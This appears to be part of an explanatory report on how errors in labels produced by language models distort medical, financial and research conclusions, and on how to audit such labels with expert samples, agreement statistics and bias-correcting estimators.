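| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% of those to the old | 93.8% | × 4.2 |

Random errors made the two drugs look more alike than they were. The second labeller was much more accurate overall, but its errors hid more of the danger, while the third labeller's errors exaggerated it. On the scale Yang and Wang used, the third labeller's bias was only slightly larger than the bias from random errors, but it came from fewer than half as many errors. A researcher who knows that errors are random can expect the true effect to be larger than the estimate, whereas systematic errors can make the estimate too large or too small.

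A real labeller could easily behave like the second one. Doctors may describe reactions to an unfamiliar drug in more varied or tentative language, and a model may miss those descriptions more often.

Yang and Wang also relabelled the data from two published studies. In a trial of a reading programme in 30 US schools, the estimated effect was 0.44 when trained people scored the pupils' essays and between 0.19 and 0.35 with scores from eight language models. The model whose scores agreed best with the human ones did not give the estimate closest to the original. In a study of Russian television news, labels from some models supported the original finding that reporters credited officials with good economic news, while labels from others suggested that officials were more likely to get the blame for bad news.

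### Tilting a financial signal

Investors and banks often reduce many labels to one number, such as the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones. Suppose a fund calculates this "tone" for airlines and food retailers, using 1,000 sentences for each industry. Correctly labelled, each set has 300 positive, 200 negative and 500 neutral sentences, but only the airlines are recovering from a slump. The labeller's only fault is that it marks 80% of sentences about narrowing losses as negative when they should be positive.

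| | Airlines | Food retailers |
|---|---|---|
| True tone | +10% | +10% |
| Sentences about narrowing losses | 150 | 10 |
| Wrongly labelled negative | 120 | 8 |
| Positive and negative labels | 180 and 320 | 292 and 208 |
| Measured tone | −14% | +8.4% |

The labels are 93.6% accurate overall, but a fund that trades on them would sell airline shares while the airlines' results are improving. A bank that uses the measured tone as a warning of default might cut the airlines' credit. If the same number of errors had been spread at random over both industries and all three labels, the measured tone would have been about +9% for each industry, and the comparison between them would still have been correct.

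These figures are invented, but one-sided errors do occur. In Vamvourellis and Mehta's tests, for example, o3-mini tended to label neutral sentences positive. A tone score built from such labels would be too high for companies that publish a lot of mild self-praise.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, tested how much a financial estimate depends on the labeller. They had five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, label headlines from 2019 on about 6,000 stocks as good, bad or neutral news, using nine prompts per model, and then estimated how the labels related to each stock's later return. For positive labels and ten-day returns, the middle 90% of estimates ran from −1.58 to 1.19, so the choice of model and prompt could reverse the estimate's sign.

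The estimates also include each model's rating of how important the news was, so they are not simply average returns after good news. The study had no expert labels for these headlines, so it cannot show which kinds of headline the models got wrong. But all 45 combinations labelled the same headlines, and they could not all have been right.

### Testing on the same faulty labels

If an organisation also tests its student model on machine labels, the score measures how often the student's answers match the labeller's. Diochnos calls the share that don't match the disagreement rate, to distinguish it from the true error rate.

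Random errors in the test labels do limited damage. On a two-class task, if a model's true accuracy is a and a random share e of the test labels is wrong, its expected score is

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If 10% of test labels are wrong, a model that is really 95% accurate scores 86%, and one that is 85% accurate scores 78%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher.

When test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, a model that has learned those errors can score higher than a more accurate one. If the labeller is right on 90% of items and a student model has learned to copy it exactly, the student will score 100% when tested on more of the labeller's output. A model that gave the correct answer every time would score only 90%. An organisation relying on these scores would choose the student and have no sign that it was the less accurate model.

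### Research conclusions drawn from machine labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how machine labels affect research findings, in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from 21 existing datasets, with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

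For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test on the human labels and the machine labels. They counted a machine-labelled result as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed no significant difference where the human labels showed one, or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

GPT-4o had the lowest rate of wrong conclusions, at 31%, which is the average of two error rates. When the human labels showed no difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26.3% of the time. When the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed it 4.3% of the time, for a combined error rate of 36.0%. The other strong models had overall rates of 32% to 35%, the smallest models about 50%, and random labels 53%.

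The rate of wrong conclusions depended heavily on the task, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to above 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology. Even a model and prompt that reached a weighted F1 of 93% on one task led to the wrong conclusion half the time. For several models and tasks, the machine's errors did more damage than random errors would have at the same F1, which again suggests that the errors were systematic.

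Some of these "wrong" conclusions are less serious than they sound. A result counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so p-values of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with machine labels lead to opposite conclusions from nearly the same evidence. Error rates approached 70% close to the threshold, but they remained substantial far from it, and the overall estimates changed little when Baumann and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the human-labelled results.

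#### Choosing a model and prompt to get a result

A researcher who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by trying different combinations of model and prompt, and a reader who saw only the chosen combination would have no way to tell. When the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference for 94.4% of hypotheses. When there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. These high figures are less surprising given that each task had at least 90 combinations to try. But even with only the seven strongest models, at least one combination produced a false difference in 69.7% of cases and at least one hid a real difference in 68.1%.

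One defence is to commit to an analysis before the labelling model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested this with seven combinations of settings that had produced a false result on an earlier model. Six of the seven no longer produced one on the first eligible model released afterwards.

#### What the corrections achieved

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using a sample of human labels to prevent wrong conclusions. Replacing some machine labels with human ones left the rate of false differences at 30% or more. Statistical methods that use the human sample to estimate and remove the machine's bias did much better, and one brought the rate down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses missed many more real differences, and their rate of missed or reversed findings was up to 60 percentage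 points higher than without a correction.

Discarding the machine labels and using only human ones worked surprisingly well. With 100 human labels, false differences appeared about 10% of the time, although a sample that small also misses many real ones. With 1,000, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used machine labels. Someone who can afford 1,000 expert labels should therefore check whether those are enough to answer the question before adding 100,000 from a model.

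#### Whether the results apply to medicine and finance

All 37 tasks that Baumann and colleagues tested come from social science, including hate speech, politeness, political ideology and the framing of news. The closest to medicine is misinformation about COVID-19, and the closest to finance is the economic position of party manifestos. They did not test clinical notes, company news or GPT-3.5, and all the models they tested are now old.

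The one-in-three rate therefore cannot be applied to a hospital or a bank. Even within social science, the rate ranges from 5% to more than 65%, so the rate for one task is a poor guide to the rate for another. The mechanism still applies in both settings, because comparing reactions to two drugs uses the same kind of statistical test as comparing two parties' manifestos.

### Evidence of real harm

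The closest clinical evidence comes from *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026), which used Qwen 2.5 32B to label whether each sentence in radiology reports described a change over time. The model's labels differed from the human ones on 103 of 1,975 sentences, or about 5%. In some of these cases the human label was wrong, but the model also made systematic mistakes on implicit references to time. The paper warns that such mistakes can bias later evaluations. For instance, developers who used the labels to score report-writing software might underrate a program that correctly described subtle changes.

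These studies document damage from wrong machine labels to student models, estimates and research conclusions, some of it in simulations. None traces a wrong label to an injured patient or a trading loss, but they were not designed to look for such cases, so finding none is weak evidence that such cases are rare. This kind of harm would also be hard to trace, because the number a doctor or trader acts on may be several steps removed from the labels behind it.

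## How to check machine labels before using them

Wrong labels are hard to trace once someone has acted on them, so an organisation should find out how many there are beforehand. The basic audit is simple. Experts label a random sample of the items without seeing the machine's answers, and someone compares the two sets of labels. In outline:

1. Fix the instructions, the model version and the example pool, and have the model label the whole batch.
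2. Draw a random sample from the batch, leaving out every item that anyone used to write the prompt or fill the pool.
3. Give the experts these items and the written guidelines, but not the machine's labels. Have at least two experts label part of the sample separately.
4. Compare the labels, both overall and for each category.

The exclusions in step 2 matter because people adjust a prompt until it works on the items they have, and a retrieval prompt can fetch an item's own expert label. Including those items in the check would overstate the machine's accuracy on the rest of the batch.

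A reply that isn't one of the permitted labels should count as an error, because dropping it would raise the model's score without improving the labels. In *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to label financial news as positive or negative, and about 2% of the replies were something else, such as "neutral".

### How many items to label

The number of items depends on the accuracy the organisation expects, p, and the margin of error it can accept, E. For 95% confidence,

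n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

With an expected accuracy of 80% and a margin of error of three points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or about 683 items. For a margin of five points, n is about 246.

| Expected accuracy | Items for ±3 points | Items for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,068 | 385 |
| 80% | 683 | 246 |
| 90% | 385 | 139 |

At the $2 per expert label assumed earlier, the 683 items cost $1,366 to label and the 246 cost $492. The size of the batch hardly affects how many items need checking, unless the sample is a large part of the batch. Someone who doesn't know what accuracy to expect can assume 50%, which gives the largest sample.

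*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset of information that Gemini models extracted from hospital discharge summaries, is a recent example of checking machine labels on a sample. Its developers expected 80% accuracy and accepted a margin of error of six percentage points, so they needed 171 cases for each section of the summaries. Two annotators labelled 50 of these cases and one annotator labelled the other 121, which measured human agreement without labelling every case twice. Accuracy was between 92.2% and 99.8%, so the margins of error were smaller than planned.

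### Rare labels need their own sample

If 5% of clinic notes record a condition, a random sample of 683 notes will contain about 34 that do. If the machine finds 80% of those, the margin of error on that figure is about 13 percentage points either way. Experts would have to read nearly 5,000 randomly chosen notes to find 246 with the condition.

Experts can read fewer notes if they sample the ones the machine flagged separately from those it didn't. Suppose the machine flags 600 of 10,000 notes. Experts read 200 of the flagged notes and find the condition in 150, so about 450 of the 600 flags are probably right. They also read 400 of the 9,400 unflagged notes and find the condition in four, which suggests the machine missed about 94 cases. Its recall is then about 450 / (450 + 94), or 83%.

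This estimate is still rough. Four cases out of 400 could mean anywhere from about 25 to 240 missed notes in the batch, which would put recall between 65% and 95%. If missed cases are the main worry, most of the extra reading should go to the unflagged notes.

Each sample also has to be weighted by the size of the group it came from. The machine was right on 546 of the 600 notes the experts read (91%), but that figure gives flagged notes far too much weight. Weighted by group size, the accuracy is 97.6%.

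An overall score can hide bad results on particular questions, even when those questions aren't rare. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), a model answered questions about patients' records for clinical registries, and 89.6% of its answers were correct. Among the 157 questions with at least 20 answers each, accuracy ranged from 12% to 100%. The model did best on questions about medication and simple events (96.1% on average) and worst on questions about when events happened (62.0%).

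### Why the experts should not see the machine's answer

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far people defer to a model's suggestions. They had 410 crowd workers label the themes in conversations about health and local problems. Five people labelled each passage, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. In the main test, workers chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked when they saw no suggestions, and 81 to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions.

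Showing reviewers the model's labels first would seriously distort an audit. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when scored against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions, though its own labels were the same in both cases. The workers were not experts and the themes were open to interpretation, so a cardiologist reading a clear note might be harder to sway. Even so, an audit can avoid the risk by hiding the model's labels until reviewers have recorded their own.

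*Astro-NER* (Evans, Sadruddin and D'Souza, 2024) provides weaker evidence on this point. Two graduate students from outside astronomy marked scientific terms in the titles of astronomy papers. At first they read abstracts, looked up terms or consulted ChatGPT. Later they also saw labels suggested by a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (explained below), fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Evans and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the suggestions led the students towards different conclusions.

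There are other explanations. The two figures come from different sets of 100 titles, and the second set may have been harder. One student did agree with the model much more than the other did (0.70 against 0.48), but the model may have been imitating her. It had learned from about 2,000 titles labelled by a single annotator, and the published counts show that she must have been that annotator.

Comparing the students with an astronomy specialist who saw no suggestions is more useful. Their agreement with him was only 0.42 and 0.35, so the model's help did not make them label as an expert would. The suggestions may have saved time, since the students labelled slightly more titles in six weeks with them than in about four months without. Suggestions can therefore be useful for producing labels, but the resulting labels are unreliable for evaluating the model that made the suggestions.

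Experts can still learn from the machine's answers after labelling the items themselves. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own judgement, and in several cases the model had correctly identified something they had missed. An organisation that does this should keep the experts' labels from both before and after they see the output. If experts reconsider only the items on which they disagreed with the machine, every label they change to match the machine's raises its score, while the mistakes they share with it go undetected.

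### Comparing the machine with the experts

The example used earlier for F1, with 100 headlines and the tag "price up", can also show how to calculate **Cohen's kappa**, the measure that discounts chance agreement:

| | Expert: yes | Expert: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine: yes | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Machine: no | 8 | 77 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two agree on 89 headlines. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of headlines and no to 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, so they would agree on 71% by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

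κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.89 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. By a common rule of thumb, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, but the agreement between experts on the same items is a better standard. Suppose a second expert also says yes to 20 of the 100 headlines and agrees with the first expert on 94. Chance agreement is then 68%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.81. The machine's kappa is lower, so the machine appears to agree with the first expert less well than a second expert would. But with only 100 headlines, the machine's kappa has a margin of error of about 0.21, so the gap could be due to chance. With 683 headlines, the margin would be about 0.08.

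Other measures of agreement account for chance differently and can give very different values. Gwet's AC1, which *MIMIC-Note-Extract* uses because most of its extractions are correct, would be about 0.85 for the table above. A machine's AC1 is therefore not comparable with the experts' kappa.

Expert agreement also helps to explain low scores. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compares models with human raters on details from medical reports. On the reason for a pathology request, the model scored 0.48 and the human raters 0.47, so the question itself was probably unclear. The human raters did better than the model on whether a melanoma report had been revised, scoring 0.59 compared with 0.30.

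*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a pass-or-fail test for comparing a model's labels with people's. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets each person aside in turn and checks whether the model or that person better matches the others. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people.

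"Well enough" includes an allowance because the model costs little to use. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 0.2 when the model is compared with experts. An expert can therefore beat the model on a net share of almost 20% of items, and the comparison still counts as a win for the model. This may be reasonable for sorting survey comments, but a hospital would probably want a smaller allowance.

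*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the same people to label every item. The test replaces one of at least three human labels on each item with the model's and checks whether disagreement rises by more than about 10%. Roughly 100 items are often enough, but that still requires 300 human labels. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the human labellers, because both use human agreement as the standard.

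### Why the model's confidence cannot choose what experts review

Having experts check only the items that the model labels with low confidence would save a lot of work, but it is safe only if that confidence is well calibrated, so that answers with a stated probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time. Nori and colleagues checked calibration on the official medical exam questions, using the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. When GPT-4 assigned a probability of about 96%, its answers were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers at a similar level.

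An organisation that used those GPT-3.5 answers without review would have accepted 45 wrong answers in every 100. The result comes from multiple-choice exams, and GPT-3.5 may have been better calibrated on easier tasks such as classifying sentiment. An organisation can check this for a particular task by grouping the items in the audit sample by confidence and counting the errors in each group. Even a badly calibrated score can be useful if errors are more common among low-confidence items, and the threshold method of Candès and colleagues relies on this kind of check.

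#### Repeated runs

Labelling each item several times shows how consistent a model is, but consistent labels can still be wrong. Megahed and colleagues had 14 models label 1,350 news articles five times each, according to whether the news would have a positive or negative effect on the company's share price the next day. Most models gave the same label all five times on 88 to 98% of the articles. But the labels matched how the shares moved relative to the market only about half the time.

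The same labels matched a news service's sentiment tags 76 to 88% of the time. The service produces its tags from keywords in headlines and subtitles, so this match rate doesn't measure accuracy against experts either.

Agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence that an answer is correct when the questions are hard. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which students put graduate-level science questions to models 50 times each. For GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the runs gave the same answer in 77% of the results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller model that reasoned step by step was wrong on 28% of its high-agreement answers. Most labelling is easier than these questions, so the error rates would usually be lower, but a model that uses the wrong meaning for a label will repeat the error in every run.

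#### Agreement between prompts and models

*Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (Aguda, Siddagangappa and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in finance. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and a small open model labelled 3,598 sentences from REFinD, the dataset of relations in company reports. Two runs of GPT-4 agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.95), and its answers to six different prompts also agreed well (0.83). Yet it matched the experts' labels on at most about 65% of the items, compared with 41% for crowd workers.

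To decide which items experts should check, Aguda and colleagues created a reliability index. It counts votes from several labellers but gives partial credit for similar labels, with experts deciding how similar each pair is. Suppose three labellers choose "employee of", "member of" and "founder of" for the same sentence, and the experts have set these similarities:

| | Employee of | Member of | Founder of |
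|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Member of | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Founder of | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

The score for "employee of" is (1 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.67, against 0.60 for "member of" and 0.53 for "founder of". The sentence therefore gets the label "employee of" and an index of 0.67, whereas a plain vote would have been a three-way tie.

Aguda and colleagues conclude that the models can replace crowd workers on the 65% of items with the highest index, and that experts should label the rest. The comparison with crowd workers doesn't show that those labels are good enough for uses that need expert quality. Accuracy also dropped among the 20% of items with the most agreement. These sentences looked easy, but most of the models made the same mistake on them, such as choosing "agreement with" where the experts chose "shares of". A rule that accepts whatever the models agree on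 would let those errors through without expert review.

Using more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared them with the majority of 100 people. If r is the average correlation between the models' errors, the panel is worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

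All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so choosing better models may not solve this.

Agreement between models is still some evidence that a label is right. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items on which it was unanimous and on about 63% of the others (calculated from the published counts), so it makes sense to send disputed items to experts first. But to estimate the accuracy of the whole batch, experts have to check a random sample of all items, including those on which every model agreed.

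### Correcting an estimate with the expert sample

Sometimes nobody needs the individual labels, only a total or an average. The audit sample can then remove the machine's bias from the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general method. For an average, it is

corrected estimate = machine average − average measured error

The machine average comes from the large set of items without expert labels. The measured error is the machine's label minus the expert's, averaged over the expert sample, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0.

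Suppose a fund wants to know what share of its headlines is positive. The machine labels 46.0% of 10,000 headlines positive. Experts label a separate random sample of 500, in which the machine wrongly marks 34 headlines positive and misses six positive ones. Its average error is (34 − 6) / 500, or 5.6 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 40.4%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the machine labels / N)

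where n is the size of the expert sample and N the number of other items. Here it is 1.96 × √(0.0769 / 500 + 0.2484 / 10,000), or 2.6 points. If the experts found 200 positive headlines in their 500, their labels alone would give 40.0% with a margin of 4.3 points. They would have to label about 1,340 headlines to get the margin down to 2.6.

Correcting the machine's labels can give a less precise estimate than using the expert labels alone. Suppose a hospital's machine flags 14% of 10,000 notes for a rare condition. In a separate random sample of 500 notes, experts find 26 cases. The machine missed three of these and wrongly flagged 47 other notes. The corrected estimate is 14.0 − 8.8 = 5.2%, which is much better than 14%, but its margin of error is 2.7 points. The expert labels alone give the same 5.2% with a margin of 1.9 points.

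*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the machine's labels less weight when they are less informative. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that machine labels reduce the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², which for a simple average is the squared correlation between machine and expert labels. By that rule, the fund would need about 71% fewer expert labels and the hospital about 25% fewer.

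The basic method makes no assumption about the machine's accuracy, but it does assume that the expert labels are right, that the sample is random and that nobody used the sample to develop the prompt. It corrects the total but none of the individual labels, so the hospital still wouldn't know which patients to call. Comparing two hospitals would require a random sample from each, since the machine may make different errors on their notes.

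### Accepting, repairing or rejecting a batch

The organisation should decide how much error it will accept before anyone sees the results. The limit depends on how serious a mistake would be, so it may be stricter for some labels than for others.

| Decision | Audit result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The low end of the margin of error meets the limit, overall and for every label that matters, and the machine agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other | Use the batch, with the experts' labels in place of the machine's on the sampled items |
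| Repair | The batch falls short, but most of the errors have a common cause | Add the missing rule or examples, or give that kind of item to experts, then relabel and audit again |
| Reject | The batch falls short and the errors have no clear pattern, or a repaired batch fails again | Use expert labels or try a different model |

Suppose the minimum accuracy is 85% and the sample has 683 items. If the machine labels 605 correctly, its accuracy is 88.6% and the low end of the confidence interval is 86.2%, so the batch passes. If it labels 590 correctly, its accuracy is 86.4% but the low end is 83.8%, so the batch fails. That batch may well be good enough, and a larger sample could show it. The organisation should set the larger size in advance, because adding a few items at a time until the result passes makes it more likely to accept a bad batch.

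A batch relabelled with a new prompt needs a new random sample, because the team has studied the errors in the first sample and the new prompt will probably do better on those items than on the rest. If the experts often disagree, they should settle the definitions before anyone evaluates the machine's labels. A batch that is too inaccurate for decisions about individual patients may still be usable for a count that is corrected for labelling errors.

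### Records to keep when the model changes

An accepted batch says little about the next one if the model has changed in between. For each batch, the organisation should keep:

- the exact model version, with the date and time of each run
- the full prompt, the settings and the rules for reading replies
- the example pool and the version of the encoder that searched it
- the raw replies, including invalid ones
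- the audit items, each expert's first label and any later correction.

These details can be impossible to recover later. The students whose results Ding analysed had not recorded which model versions they used, so Ding had to repeat part of the comparison with named versions, on only 48 questions.

When a provider replaces a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, the organisation can run the new version on the saved audit items and compare its labels with the old version's, item by item. Comparing only the total number of errors can miss a problem, because a new version can correct 40 old errors and introduce 40 new ones, all on one rare label. The saved items remain a fair test only while nobody uses them to improve the prompt. If the text to be labelled has changed, for instance because a hospital adopted a new form, experts need to label a fresh sample.
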